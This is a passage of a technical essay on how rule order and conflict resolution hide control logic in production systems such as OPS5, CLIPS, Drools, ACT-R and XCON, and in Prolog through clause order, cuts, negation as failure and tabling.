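| MEA | REFER | REFER |
| Random | either | either |

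With the original facts, the credit history arrives last. APPROVE begins to match at that point, so the depth strategy chooses it. Simplicity and complexity normally rank rules in opposite orders, but they agree here because the two rules need the same number of tests, and both strategies then put the newer match first. Only MEA gives the same definite result in both columns.

With a higher salience, REFER would fire first in every row. Unlike recency, salience is written in the rule, where an auditor can read it. But to tell whether a rule with a salience of 10 will fire first, the auditor must also look up the salience of every other rule that might match at the same time.

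CLIPS orders the remaining ties "arbitrarily (not randomly)". The order in which the programmer defined the rules can affect the result, but the effect depends on the software version, and the manual warns programmers not to rely on it. CLIPS's *Defrule Construct*, from a later edition, repeats the point. These ties are harder to notice than ties broken at random, because a program can behave the same way in every test and then change when someone upgrades the interpreter.

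The CLIPS user's guide does not recommend any one of the seven strategies for general use. Judging which strategy is better is difficult without considering the application, and sometimes difficult even when the application is taken into account.

Drools, a rule engine for business software, also puts matching rules on an agenda. Red Hat's *Default Conflict Resolution Strategies*, from the Drools 5 manual, describes how the engine orders them first by salience and then by last-in, first-out, which favors the newest matches. The order of any that remain is arbitrary. Red Hat advises programmers not to count on rules firing in a particular order, but it offers explicit tools for programs that need one, such as agenda groups, which divide the rules into sets. Red Hat's *State example decisions (forward chaining and conflict resolution)* shows the same job done with salience and then with agenda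 groups.

Some Drools programs can follow this advice easily. Apache KIE's *Drools rule engine* includes two rules for driving licences, one that rejects applicants under 18 and one that rejects applications with the wrong date. Both rules mark the application as invalid and neither can undo that, so it makes no difference which fires first.

Drools can also remove some of the dependence on order. A rule can insert a fact "logically", and the engine then withdraws the fact as soon as the conditions that supported it stop being true. In Apache KIE's example, the engine removes a child's bus pass from memory when the passenger turns 18. If Rule 2 in the warehouse example inserted its shipping instruction logically, the engine would delete the instruction once Rule 1 had blocked the account. Previously, this repair took a third rule.

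KnowledgeWorks, a rule system from LispWorks, gives programmers the most freedom. They build a strategy from a list of tactics, such as priority, recency, specificity and the order of rules in the file, each of which can be reversed. The interpreter applies the tactics in order until one instantiation is left. If several remain after the last tactic, the choice is unspecified. The LispWorks manual for version 8.1 still lists these tactics.

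Programmers can also write their own tactics, but must declare whether each one depends on data that can change while the program runs. The *KnowledgeWorks and Prolog User Guide* (LispWorks, 2001) warns that a wrong declaration leads to incorrect conflict resolution. The guide's 2011 edition notes that recency does much the same job as the OPS5-style lex tactic but runs more efficiently, so programmers may choose it for speed, a reason unrelated to what the rules should conclude.

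| Engine | Numeric priority | Main criterion after that | Remaining ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS5 | none | newest facts, then most tests | arbitrary |
| CLIPS | salience, always first | one of seven strategies | arbitrary, may vary with the version |
| Drools 5 | salience, always first | newest matches | arbitrary |
| KnowledgeWorks | optional, in any position | the programmer's own list | unspecified |

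Other systems' versions of LEX can differ from OPS5's. CLIPS gives negated conditions artificial time tags when it applies LEX, whereas OPS5 gives them none, so a negated condition can win a time-tag comparison in CLIPS but plays no part in one in OPS5. The LispWorks manual says that its tactics lex and specificity, in that order, are equivalent to OPS5's LEX. Yet it describes lex as preferring the list of time tags that runs out first, while Forgy's LEX prefers the one that doesn't. If one rule matches only fact 4 and another matches facts 4 and 1, the second rule fires first by Forgy's description, but the first rule does by the manual's. This may just be an error in the manual, but anyone moving a program from OPS5 would have to run a test to find out.

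### Exchanging the strategy in ACT-R

Psychologists model human thinking with ACT-R, a production system that John R. Anderson introduced. Each rule has a utility, a number that changes with experience, and the matching rule with the highest utility fires. This selection method is hard to replace in the standard software. *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2014) reimplements the core of the system in Constraint Handling Rules so that users can change the method without changing the model's own rules.

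Gall and Frühwirth tried it on a simple model that plays rock, paper, scissors. The three rules that choose the moves start with equal utilities, and other rules recognise a win, a loss or a draw. ACT-R normally adds random noise to the utilities, but they switched it off where they could to make the results easier to compare.

Two of their strategies learn from results in different ways. The one in ACT-R 6.0 moves a rule's utility U part of the way towards the reward R it has just received:

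U(new) = U(old) + α(R − U(old))

Here α is the learning rate, and R gets smaller as the reward takes longer to arrive. The older strategy, from ACT-R 5.0, calculates U = PG − C, where P is the rule's success rate, G is the value of the goal and C is the average time taken. In this experiment, a draw changed nothing under either strategy.

Each sample consisted of 20 games. There was one sample against an opponent who always played rock and 20 against an opponent who chose between rock and paper:

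| Opponent | Reward strategy: wins, draws, losses | Success and cost strategy: wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 19, 0, 1 | 0, 20, 0 |
| Rock or paper (average) | 10.4, 3.9, 5.7 | 8.9, 9.1, 2.0 |

The reward strategy's better result in the first row is largely due to how ACT-R breaks ties. When utilities are equal, the choice depends on the order of the rules in the source code. Gall and Frühwirth found that this behaviour is undocumented and differs between versions 5.0 and 6.0, and they arranged their rules to match each version. With the older strategy, the model opened with rock and drew. All three utilities stayed at 19.95, so it played rock in all 20 games. With the reward strategy, it opened with scissors, lost, switched to paper and won the other 19 games. If it had opened with rock, it would also have drawn every game, because its utilities would never have changed.

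The game records for the second opponent show how long the effect of a single tie can last. The reward strategy again opened with scissors every time. In nine samples the opponent began with rock, so the model lost the first game and played paper from then on. In the other eleven, the opponent began with paper, so scissors won and the model played it in all 20 games. In one of those eleven samples, the model lost 13 games to rock.

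The averages don't show that one strategy is better, either. The reward strategy won more games, but the older one lost so few that its margin of wins over losses was larger, 6.9 against 4.7.

Gall and Frühwirth built the model to test their software, not to describe realistically how people play, and they note that noise would usually remove such differences. A third strategy, which estimates costs partly at random, did escape the endless draws.

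They also added refraction, which they believe nobody had implemented for ACT-R before. Richard Young had proposed it in 2003 because modellers were inserting artificial signals to make their rules fire in a fixed order, much as Moran did with his tags. Refraction prevents an instantiation from firing twice, so modellers need fewer of these signals. *A Decidable Confluence Test for Cognitive Models in ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2017) later used the translation into Constraint Handling Rules to check whether a model's result depends on the order of its rules.

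## Control hidden in XCON's rules and attempts to make it explicit

XCON configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. It took a customer's order for cabinets, disk drives, circuit boards and cables, added whatever was missing, and printed diagrams of where each part should go. John McDermott built the first version at Carnegie-Mellon under the name R1. McDermott's paper *R1* (1980) describes a program of 772 rules written in OPS4, the predecessor of OPS5.

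After seven years of growth, XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change. Its rules held facts about computers and also had to make the program do things in the right order.

### Goals and contexts

In OPS5 any rule can fire as soon as its conditions hold, but some steps must happen in order. For example, nobody can choose the cables for a computer before knowing where its parts will stand. The programmer can choose between the LEX and MEA conflict resolution strategies but cannot write a new one, so the rules themselves have to encode the order of work. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes an OPS5 program that turned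 astronomers' requests into detailed observing parameters. The rules printed in the paper all begin with a condition about the current goal, for example that merging exposures is the active goal and finding possible merges is the current task. These rules cannot fire until another rule puts that goal into working memory.

R1 did the same with what McDermott calls contexts, one for each subtask. A context symbol in working memory recorded the subtask's name, whether it was active, and how recently it had become active. Nearly every rule had two conditions requiring that its own context be active and that no other active context had become active more recently.

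When a rule detects that a subtask is due, it adds the subtask's context symbol. The rules for that context then fire until they have nothing left to do. An exit rule, which has only the two context conditions, then switches the context off, and the program returns to its previous task. While configuring one order of 142 components, R1 entered the context for assigning power supplies six separate times, much as a conventional program calls a subroutine.

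The exit rule fires last because OPS4 gives priority to special cases. If one instantiation uses all the facts of another and at least one more, it fires first. The exit rule uses only the context symbol, so every other matching rule in the context is a special case of it. LEX would give the same order, since extra facts can only improve an instantiation's rank. But nothing in the exit rule itself specifies this order. An auditor who read it as a statement would see "if you are assigning power supplies, stop assigning power supplies" and would have good reason to delete it.

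Of the 772 rules, 96 opened contexts and 84 closed them. McDermott noted, with some embarrassment, that a single general rule could replace all 84. In the average rule about configuring computers, 27% of the conditions were context conditions. The context names were symbols with no description attached, so the program did not record what each context was for.

### One rule taken apart

One of R1's rules assigns a disk drive to a massbus, a channel that connects disk and tape drives to the computer. Some drives have one port and some have two, and a two-port drive connects to two massbuses. In slightly simplified form, the rule has these conditions:

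| Condition | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| The newest active context is distributing massbus devices | sequencing |
| A one-port disk drive has no massbus yet | domain knowledge |
| No two-port disk drive is still waiting for a massbus | both |
| The number of devices each massbus should take is known | sequencing |
| Some massbus already has a disk drive and should take more | mostly domain knowledge |
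| The type of cable from the previous device is known | sequencing |

If they all hold, the program assigns the drive to that massbus.

The two conditions that something "is known" make the rule wait until other rules have finished a calculation or looked up a part. The condition about two-port drives is harder to classify because it expresses a requirement about hardware layout as an order of steps in the program. Digital's engineers wanted two-port drives to come before one-port drives along the massbus, and R1 achieved this by placing all the two-port drives first.

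Without the sequencing, the rule would be roughly "a one-port disk drive can go on any massbus with room for it, behind the two-port drives". An engineer could check that rule against a manual, but it would no longer be enough to run the program.

McDermott regarded the sequencing as more than programming. The experts he interviewed could readily describe the subtasks and their order, and he took the contexts largely from them. For instance, memory and unibus adaptors (which connect another kind of channel) have to go into the cabinets before the program assigns massbus devices, because the space left over limits how many massbus devices the computer can have. Human beginners often made such decisions in the wrong order and had to go back. R1 almost never went back, except when fitting modules into boxes, so it relied on having the order right. An auditor checking R1's expertise would have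 to check the order of its contexts as well as its claims about hardware.

### Exceptions that depend on winning

The experts tended to describe each subtask in the form "do y, unless z". McDermott turned the first part into an ordinary rule and each exception into a separate special-case rule.

The ordinary rule for power supplies applies to any module on the computer's main bus. It installs a supply if the module is in a cabinet and both a supply and a space for it are available. A unibus adaptor is one of these modules, but its supply also needs a regulator. A special-case rule therefore repeats the ordinary conditions, adds that the module is a unibus adaptor and that a regulator is available, and installs both parts. Both rules match an adaptor, but OPS4 fires the special case first because it uses one more fact, the regulator. This fills the space, so the ordinary rule no longer matches.

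If the ordinary rule fired first, the adaptor would get a supply with no regulator, and the special-case rule would have no space left to use. The ordinary rule on its own gives the wrong result for adaptors. Like the shortened leap-year rule, it causes no errors only because another rule fires before it.

Another special-case rule adds a regulator to the order when one is missing. Judging by McDermott's English version, this rule matches the same facts as the ordinary one, because the absence of a regulator is not a fact in memory. If the program ran in OPS5, it could not use recency to choose between the two rules, and whether the customer received a regulator would depend on the number of tests in each rule.

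Often the choice made no difference. If R1 had three identical disk drives to place, it could start with any of them, and McDermott was content to leave such cases to OPS4.

### From 772 rules to 6,200

In 1980 McDermott thought that refining a program like R1 was "quite easy". When an expert objected to a configuration, the context usually made it obvious where to look for the faulty rule. McDermott then copied the rule and added a condition for the case it had missed. Contexts also limited how far a mistake could spread. On average, no more than about eight rules could fire directly after a given rule, and over 20 sample orders the average was about two. In a formal trial, six experts checked 50 configurations and found 12 errors in R1's knowledge, which its developers corrected. Of the more than 300 orders that followed, only nine were configured unacceptably.

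That record is good evidence that R1 worked and that someone who knew it well could repair it. But the repair method had a drawback that would have been hard to notice when R1 had 772 rules. Copying a rule and adding a condition left the original rule in place, still wrong about the exception, so each such repair added another pair of rules whose result depended on which fired first.

Writers on XCON's later trouble mostly stressed causes other than hidden control. Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback to surface after deployment, and cites Digital's estimate that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year. New products would have forced many of those changes however the company had written its rules. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, point to XCON's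 size and frequent changes, but add that the function of a rule in a large system is usually not well specified, which makes the rule hard to understand and modify. This is closer to hidden control, since a condition about a missing two-port drive makes little sense to someone who does not know its purpose. Covrigaru and Kieras blame conflict resolution directly, but they were writing about models of human thinking rather than XCON.

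Product changes probably determined how many rules the programmers had to edit, while hidden control made each edit harder. R1 already had its contexts and special cases when McDermott found it easy to change, but it was then an eighth of its later size, and he had written the first version himself. The Hubble program shows the difficulty of changing rules without the original programmer's knowledge. Eight months after the program went into operation, its designer handed it to a programmer with little previous exposure to the project. The rules were grouped into files by goal, so anyone adding a rule about merging exposures could find plenty of examples to copy. But Lindenmayer and colleagues found that working out what else the new rule might affect was formidable for a newcomer.

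Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. Soloway and colleagues published their assessment of RIME's potential to make maintenance easier while the rewriting was still under way, so it was a forecast, made before programmers had spent years changing the finished system. Co-author Judith Bachant belonged to Digital's Intelligent Systems Technology Group, according to KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, and had already written *The Taming of R1* (1986) with Arnold van de Brug and McDermott. She would know better than an outsider which changes caused trouble, but would also have more reason to hope that the company's new language would fix it. A stronger test would have programmers who had written neither version make the same changes to each, and compare how long they took and how many mistakes they made.

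### PPS and the end of conflict resolution

Covrigaru and Kieras tried to remove all hidden control from the interpreter. They complained that a rule might fail to fire because another rule outranked it or because it had fired before, and that neither reason was visible in the rule itself. In their view, this could destroy the modularity of production rules so completely that a programmer might as well write ordinary Lisp.

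PPS therefore has no conflict resolution and no refraction. On every cycle, each rule whose conditions hold fires once for each way it matches. It fires again on the next cycle if its conditions still hold. Any preference between rules has to appear in their conditions.

If R1's power-supply rules ran in PPS, the ordinary rule and the special case for adaptors would fire together, and the program would try to install the supply twice. The programmer would have to add "and the module is not a unibus adaptor" to the ordinary rule. An auditor could then approve the rule as it stands, because it would no longer be wrong about adaptors. But the programmer would have to lengthen the ordinary rule for every new exception, work that OPS4's preference for special cases had saved McDermott.

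PPS does not make carelessly written rules safe, either. In the warehouse example, both rules match at the start, so PPS fires both on the first cycle, blocking the account and shipping the goods. The result is wrong every time, though it no longer depends on which rule the interpreter picks. The blocking rule would then keep firing on every cycle, because nothing removes the order from memory.

The PPS interpreter still follows one convention about order. Within a cycle, it carries out all deletions before any additions, so if one rule deletes a fact while another adds it, the fact stays. A reader would have to know this to predict the result from the two rules.

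Covrigaru and Kieras accepted that PPS might be less compact and powerful than other production systems, and they gave less weight to speed and capacity. They reported good experience with several modelling projects, which is encouraging for psychologists but is weak evidence of how PPS would work in a program with thousands of rules and new products every month.

### Declaring how to choose

CLASP, a system by Yen and colleagues, still chooses between competing pieces of knowledge, but programmers must declare how it should choose. A rule calls a named operation, such as displaying the status of a car, and leaves the details to separate methods that describe ways to carry out the operation in different situations. Each operation has its own sequence of filters for choosing among the methods that apply.

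The default sequence has three filters. The first removes any method the programmer has declared less preferable than another candidate. The second removes any method if a more specific one also applies. The third keeps only the most recently defined method. A programmer can replace this sequence for any operation. For the car, it makes sense to keep all the most specific methods, so that the driver sees warnings about both the tyres and the brakes.

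CLASP also defines "more specific" more carefully than OPS5. One method is more specific than another if both belong to the same operation and the second applies whenever the first does. OPS5 ranked the two penicillin rules by counting their tests, but in CLASP neither would be more specific, because a patient can have either a fever or an allergy without the other.

CLASP can also use definitions to find relationships that are not obvious from the wording. Suppose one method applies to a person with a child who both is a college graduate and owns a car, and another to a "successful father" with a daughter who owns a car. If the knowledge base defines a successful father as one whose children are all college graduates, CLASP can infer that the second method is more specific.

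An operation for installing power supplies could have a general method and a more specific one for unibus adaptors. For an adaptor, the filter would discard the general method for that call, so the general method could not run afterwards as the full-fare rule did in OPS5.

This puts the policy where a reader can find it, but order can still matter. If neither penicillin method has a declared preference, the default is to choose the one defined last, so rearranging the definitions in a file could change the treatment. Comparing methods can take a lot of computation, because the number of possible ways to match up their variables grows exponentially. CLASP needs formal definitions and several shortcuts to keep the search manageable. Yen and colleagues use a simple example to argue that maintenance would be easier, but they don't show how much time the system would have saved Digital.

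### Mapping the connections between rules

As a less drastic remedy for the Hubble program, Lindenmayer and colleagues left its rules and goals in place and proposed a map of how the rules could affect one another.

On this map, one rule feeds another if something in its actions matches one of the other's conditions. For example, one rule creates a record that two parallel exposures might be merged. It feeds a second rule that deletes the record if the first exposure is an acquisition, which the telescope uses to find its target. If a programmer adds a new rule that creates a fact, the map shows which rules the fact could help to trigger. If the new rule deletes a fact, the map shows which other rules might have been about to use it.

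They also proposed a measure of how tightly connected a rule base is: the number of connections divided by n², where n is the number of rules. A value of 1 would mean that any rule could interfere with any other. Even a low value can leave a maintainer with many rules to read. In a system of 6,200 rules, a value of 0.01 would mean that each rule feeds an average of 62 others.

By the same definition, a rule that activates a goal feeds every rule that requires that goal. The map therefore mixes connections that exist only for sequencing with connections about telescopes or exposures, and a maintainer still has to tell them apart. It also includes every connection that could occur with any possible data. The facts in memory and the conflict resolution strategy determine which of these occur on a particular run. Lindenmayer and colleagues had not yet built the tool when they published the proposal.

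## Clause order, goal order, cut and negation in Prolog

XCON's rules encoded the order of work in their conditions, whereas Prolog follows the order of the clauses in the program and of the conditions within each clause. Prolog has no conflict set, and its interpreter does not rank matches by how recent or specific they are.

### How the search runs

The Prolog rule `path(X, Y) :- edge(X, Y).` means "there is a path from X to Y if there is an edge from X to Y". `:-` stands for "if", a comma between conditions stands for "and", and a word that begins with a capital letter is a variable. Programmers call the conditions goals because the interpreter has to prove each one.

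Apt, in *The Logic Programming Paradigm and Prolog*, describes a search that goes roughly like this:

1. Take the leftmost goal that is still unproved.
2. Go down the program from the top to the first clause whose conclusion matches the goal. Matching, or unification, gives the variables on either side whatever values make the two expressions identical.
3. Put the clause's own goals in place of the goal it matched, and return to step 1. If no goals are left, report an answer.
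4. If no clause matches, go back to the most recent goal that still has untried clauses, undo every value assigned since then, and try the next clause. If there is no such goal, answer "no".

Step 4 is backtracking. The search is depth-first, meaning the interpreter follows one line of proof to its end before it tries another. To get another answer, the user types a semicolon, and the interpreter backtracks as if the last attempt had failed.

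### Four versions of one program

This program finds routes through a network with two links:

```
edge(a, b).
edge(b, c).

path(X, Y) :- edge(X, Y).
path(X, Y) :- path(X, Z), edge(Z, Y).
```

The last clause builds longer routes. There is a path from X to Y if there is a path from X to some place Z and an edge from Z to Y. The clause is left-recursive, meaning its first goal uses the same relation as its conclusion.

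Suppose a user asks whether `path(a, c)` holds. The direct-edge clause fails because `edge(a, c)` is not in the program. The recursive clause requires `path(a, Z)` and then `edge(Z, c)`. The direct-edge clause proves `path(a, Z)` with `Z = b`, and `edge(b, c)` is a stored fact, so the answer is yes.

If the user asks for another answer, the interpreter goes back to `path(a, Z)` to look for another Z. It tries the recursive clause next, whose first goal is again a path from a to an unknown node. This produces Z = c, which fails because no edge leads from c to c. The interpreter then backtracks into the inner path goal, where it tries the recursive clause again, and this repeats forever.

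With the two `path` clauses swapped, every attempt to prove a path from `a` starts with the recursive clause, whose first goal is another path from `a`. The interpreter never reaches the direct-edge clause and never returns an answer.

Restoring the original clause order and swapping the two goals instead changes the recursive clause to `path(X, Y) :- edge(Z, Y), path(X, Z).` The interpreter first looks for an edge into c and finds the one from b. It then needs `path(a, b)`, which the direct-edge clause proves. If the user asks for another answer, the interpreter looks for edges into b and then into a, finds none into a, and stops.

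| Upper path clause | Goals in the recursive clause | First answer | Search for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct edge | path, then edge | yes | never ends |
| recursive | path, then edge | never comes | never ends |
| direct edge | edge, then path | yes | ends |
| recursive | edge, then path | yes | ends |

All four programs have the same logical meaning, because "A and B" means the same as "B and A", and a list of statements means the same in any order. Swapping clauses changes only the order in which the interpreter visits the branches of the tree of possible proofs. Swapping goals produces a different tree, which in this case is finite.

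In practice, an endless search usually stops soon because the machine runs out of memory. In lesson *3.2 Clause ordering, goal ordering, and termination* of their Prolog course, Blackburn, Bos and Striegnitz (2003) make the same rearrangement to a program about five generations of mothers and daughters. The original program can prove that Rose descends from Martha, but the rearranged one stops with an error message about lack of stack space.

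The safe goal order is safe only for some data. If someone adds the fact `edge(c, a)`, the network contains a loop. The third program in the table still says yes to `path(a, c)`, but when the user asks for more answers, it works backwards from c to b to a, arrives at c again, and keeps repeating the same yes. If the network also has a place d with no links, the program never answers whether a path leads from d to c, although the right answer is no. An auditor would therefore have to check the network as well as the clauses and their order.

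Left recursion can also occur in a rule that looks obviously correct, such as "X is married to Y if Y is married to X". If this rule comes before the facts about who is married, Prolog never answers any query about a marriage. The usual fix is to define a second relation, with one clause for each direction, that looks up the stored marriages and never calls itself.

### What order can do to a pure program

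A pure Prolog program contains only facts and rules, with no cut, negation or other built-in commands. Changing the order of its clauses or goals can make it give its answers in a different sequence, work harder, miss answers or run forever. It cannot produce a false answer, because each step of a successful search applies a clause from the program, so the answer follows from the clauses. The interpreter returns "no" only after it has exhausted every possible proof, so the clauses do not support the claim in any order. One ordering of a pure program may therefore answer a question while another runs forever, but two orderings cannot give opposite answers.

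Sometimes logically equivalent rules differ only in how much work they take to run. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Procedural Control*, define an ancestor in three logically equivalent ways. To check whether Sam is Sue's ancestor, one version searches down from Sam through his children, one searches up from Sue through her parents, and one searches in both directions. If people have more than two children on average, the upward search is best, because nobody has more than two parents.

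In other cases, clause order decides whether a program produces any answers at all. Blackburn and colleagues define the whole numbers with two clauses, which state that 0 is a number and that the successor of a number is a number. When a user asks for numbers, the program returns 0, 1, 2 and so on for as long as the user wants. If the clauses are swapped, it returns none, though it can still confirm that 3 is a number, as the original can.

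Kowalski's aim that order should affect only effort fails here because depth-first search can follow an endless branch forever and never reach the others. A search that advanced all branches in turn would find `path(a, c)` in every version of the program, but it would not always stop. *XSB* (2010), which describes a Prolog system of that name, points out that a left-recursive program of this kind has an infinite search tree, so no complete search of it can terminate.

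The guarantee that a pure program gives only correct answers has one gap, which is unrelated to order. Unification should include an occurs check, which refuses to match a variable with an expression containing that same variable, but Prolog systems normally omit it to save time. Apt notes that in rare cases this makes unification unsound. Suppose a program contains the single fact `has_mother(X, mother(X))`, meaning that the mother of any X is `mother(X)`. A user asks whether anybody is their own mother, `has_mother(Y, Y)`. To answer yes, the interpreter has to make Y equal to `mother(Y)`, which no finite expression can satisfy. The interpreter answers no if it runs the check but yes if it doesn't, and the user could not find the reason by rereading the fact.

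### Cuts that save work and cuts that change answers

Backtracking wastes effort when the programmer knows there is nothing more to find. The programmer can prevent this with the cut, written `!`, which is a goal that always succeeds. Once the interpreter passes the cut, it may not look for other proofs of the goals to the cut's left in that clause or try any later clause for the goal it was proving. According to the SICStus Prolog manual page *4.2.3.1 The Cut*, a programmer who reads the program as logic should ignore the cut.

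For some cuts that advice is sound. These two clauses find the larger of two numbers, where `=<` means "is at most":

```
max(X, Y, Y) :- X =< Y, !.
max(X, Y, X) :- X > Y.
```

If the first comparison succeeds, the second must fail, so the cut only stops the interpreter from running a needless test. Programmers call this a green cut. Removing it or swapping the clauses would not change any answer.

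It is tempting to go one step further and delete the second comparison, since the interpreter reaches the lower clause only if the upper one has failed:

```
max(X, Y, Y) :- X =< Y, !.
max(X, Y, X).
```

This program correctly gives 3 as the maximum of 2 and 3. But in lesson *10.1 The cut*, Blackburn, Bos and Striegnitz (2003) warn that it can go wrong when the question already includes a value for the maximum. For example, `max(2, 3, 2)` tests whether 2 is the maximum of 2 and 3. The conclusion of the upper clause requires the second and third values to be equal. They are 3 and 2, so the match fails before the interpreter compares the first two values or reaches the cut. The lower clause requires only that the first and third values be equal. Both are 2, so the program says yes.

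A cut that changes the meaning of a program is a red cut. SICStus Prolog repairs this one by delaying part of the match until after the cut. In the version above, the upper clause would become `max(X, Y, Z) :- X =< Y, !, Z = Y.` Any numbers now match the head of this clause. The comparison succeeds, the interpreter passes the cut, and the test `2 = 3` fails. The query then fails too, because the cut prevents the interpreter from trying the other clause.

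The repaired program answers correctly, but its lower clause still means that the maximum of any two numbers is the first. Like the shortened leap-year rule, the clause is false by itself but causes no errors in its current position. If someone moved it to the top, the program would give 2 as the maximum of 2 and 3. An auditor who followed the manual's advice and ignored the cut would reject a working program, while one who accepted the clause because the program worked would be relying on the clause's position.

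The same cut can be green for one question and red for another. In an example from SICStus Prolog, a cut stops a list-searching program after its first match. This is fine for checking whether b is in [a, b, c], but when the program is used to list the members of [d, e, f], it returns only d. If a larger program then looks for a member that comes after d in the alphabet, it gets "no".

Programmers put up with this because cuts can prevent useless searching. Simon Fraser University's *Logic and Control in Prolog* gives the case of a program that finds 5 in a long list and then tests whether 5 is less than 4. The test fails, so without a cut the interpreter searches the rest of the list, finds a second 5 and makes the same test again. Apt calls the cut one of Prolog's most criticised features and explains that using it properly takes a good understanding of how the interpreter computes. Prolog's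 if-then-else, which contains a cut, is a neater way to write the most common use. Even so, the international standard for Prolog needs 17 steps to describe how it works. Blackburn and colleagues advise programmers to get a clear program working without cuts first and to add them only for speed.

### Negation as failure

Prolog clauses cannot state that something is false. Prolog makes up for this with a command, `not`, which most systems write as `\+` and which two clauses can define:

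```
not(G) :- G, !, fail.
not(G).
```

The goal `fail` always fails. If the interpreter can prove G, it passes the cut and reaches `fail`. The cut has ruled out the lower clause, so `not(G)` fails. If every way of proving G fails, the interpreter moves to the lower clause, which succeeds. Under this rule, called negation as failure, `not(G)` succeeds when the search for a proof of G ends without finding one. The definition depends on a red cut and on the order of its clauses. With the lower clause on top, `not(G)` would succeed for every G.

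Suppose a program holds two facts, that Bill is a student and that Joe is married, and a rule for finding single students:

```
student(bill).
married(joe).

single_student(X) :- not(married(X)), student(X).
```

Asked for a single student, Prolog answers "no". With the two goals swapped, so that `student(X)` comes first, it answers Bill.

In the first version, X has no value when the interpreter reaches `not(married(X))`. The interpreter tries to prove `married(X)` for any X and succeeds with Joe, so the negation fails without Bill being considered. In the second version, `student(X)` has already set X to Bill. The interpreter tries to prove that Bill is married, cannot, and accepts him. Quintus Prolog's *"is-not-provable" vs. "is-not-true"* explains that a negated goal with an unset variable tests whether the goal has "no provable instances". A person reading the rule would naturally take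 it to be about one particular X.

The first version does work for named people. In a CLIP Lab tutorial, a nearly identical program correctly accepts one student by name, but answers "no" when asked to find any such student. A programmer who tested the rule only on named individuals would see nothing wrong. In strict logic, `not(married(X))` should produce every X who is not married, but CLIP Lab points out that there would probably be infinitely many.

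Programmers can avoid the trouble by writing safe clauses and putting the positive goals before the negated ones. UT Austin's course notes *Prolog* (2011) call a clause safe if every variable in it also appears in one of its positive goals, not counting equations. In a session shown in the notes, the clause "X is female if X is not male" breaks this rule. Prolog confirms that one member of the family is female, but answers "no" when asked to find anyone who is female. Adding the condition that X is a person makes the clause safe. According to Apt, negation in Prolog agrees with ordinary logical negation only if the negated goal has no unset variables and the attempt to prove it always ends.

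In a pure program, a bad goal order might keep the interpreter from ever reaching Bill, but it could not produce a "no". Here the interpreter finishes its search and answers "no" to a query that the facts support. Negating that query can then turn the false "no" into a false "yes". If a university closes a hostel when `not(single_student(X))` succeeds, the bad goal order will cause it to close the hostel while Bill is living there.

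Negation can also run forever. Prolog evaluates `not(G)` by trying to prove G, so negating an endless path search is also endless. If G has a proof, clause order may determine whether Prolog finds it. For example, `not` can correctly reject a stored couple if the facts about marriages come before the rule that reverses them, but it never returns if the rule comes first.

Some wrong conclusions come from missing facts, and reordering does not fix them. Simon Fraser University's page has a rule that lets two people marry if, among other things, they are not siblings. The database does not record the parents of Albert and Alice. If non-siblings are defined as people with different known parents, Prolog can prove neither that the two are siblings nor that they are not, so it answers "no" to both questions. If the programmer redefines non-siblings using negation as failure, Prolog concludes that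 they are not siblings, only because nobody entered their parents. This is the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the program cannot prove as false. It is reasonable for a complete list of flights but dangerous when data is missing, as in an incomplete family register.

### Tabling

Tabling deals with endless searches by keeping a table of the goals the interpreter has tried and the answers it has found for each. When the same goal comes up again, the interpreter uses the stored answers instead of starting a new search.

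With tabling, the left-recursive path program no longer loops forever. The interpreter creates a table for "places reachable from a" and enters b, which the direct-edge clause supplies. The recursive clause then calls the same goal. Because that goal already has a table, the interpreter takes b from it, follows the edge from b and enters c. No edge leads out of c, so the table is complete with b and c. If there is also an edge from c back to a, the interpreter enters a as well, then stops because a leads only to b, which is already in the table.

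Tabling is close to running add-only rules until no rule can add anything, and it reaches the part of the same least fixed point that the question needs. In some systems the programmer only has to add one line. *Memoisation* (2017) gives the declaration `:- table path/2`. With this line, a left-recursive program returns b and c without duplicates instead of looping. Arias and Carro (2018), in *Description, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Generic Design for Tabled CLP*, compared left- and right-recursive versions of a program that computes distances. The left-recursive version ran forever under ordinary search, but both versions finished and found all the answers with tabling.

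Tabling began in natural-language parsing, and the XSB system brought it to Prolog in 1994. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) reports that tabling guarantees complete and correct answers for any pure program without function symbols (symbols such as "successor of" that can build ever larger expressions). Programs with function symbols lose this guarantee. *Cyclic Graphs and Memoization in Pure λ-Calculus* (2026) gives the general condition that tabling halts whenever the search meets only finitely many distinct states. A request to list all whole numbers does not meet this condition and would add entries to the table for ever.

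Tabling uses memory. *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System* (2026) measured left-recursive searches on very large networks. Computing time grew in proportion to network size up to 100 or 200 million edges, but in one case the tables took up 14.5 of the machine's 16 gigabytes of memory. ErgoAI used three to four times as much table space as XSB, and ran three to four times slower, because it also stores the information it needs to explain its answers.

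Tabling also works badly with the cut, because a table is useful only if the interpreter finds all the answers, and a cut stops the search early. *Linear Tabulated Resolution Based on Prolog Control Strategy* notes that some tabling methods forbid tabled goals within the scope of a cut, and proposes a method that stays closer to Prolog's usual order. Some Prolog systems still have no tabling, according to *A Prolog Program for Bottom-up Evaluation* (2025). Tabling also would not fix the faulty maximum program or the rule about single students, both of which finish promptly with the wrong answer.

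### Answer set programming

Answer set programming abandons Prolog's search order. Its rules look much like Prolog's and can contain `not`, but a program's meaning is a collection of stable models, or answer sets. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz defined these in 1988 without mentioning order.

A set of facts is stable if it equals the least fixed point of a reduced version of the program. The reduction deletes every rule with a condition "not q" where q is in the set, then deletes the negated conditions from the other rules, since the set satisfies them. The rules that remain can only add facts, so they have a single least fixed point.

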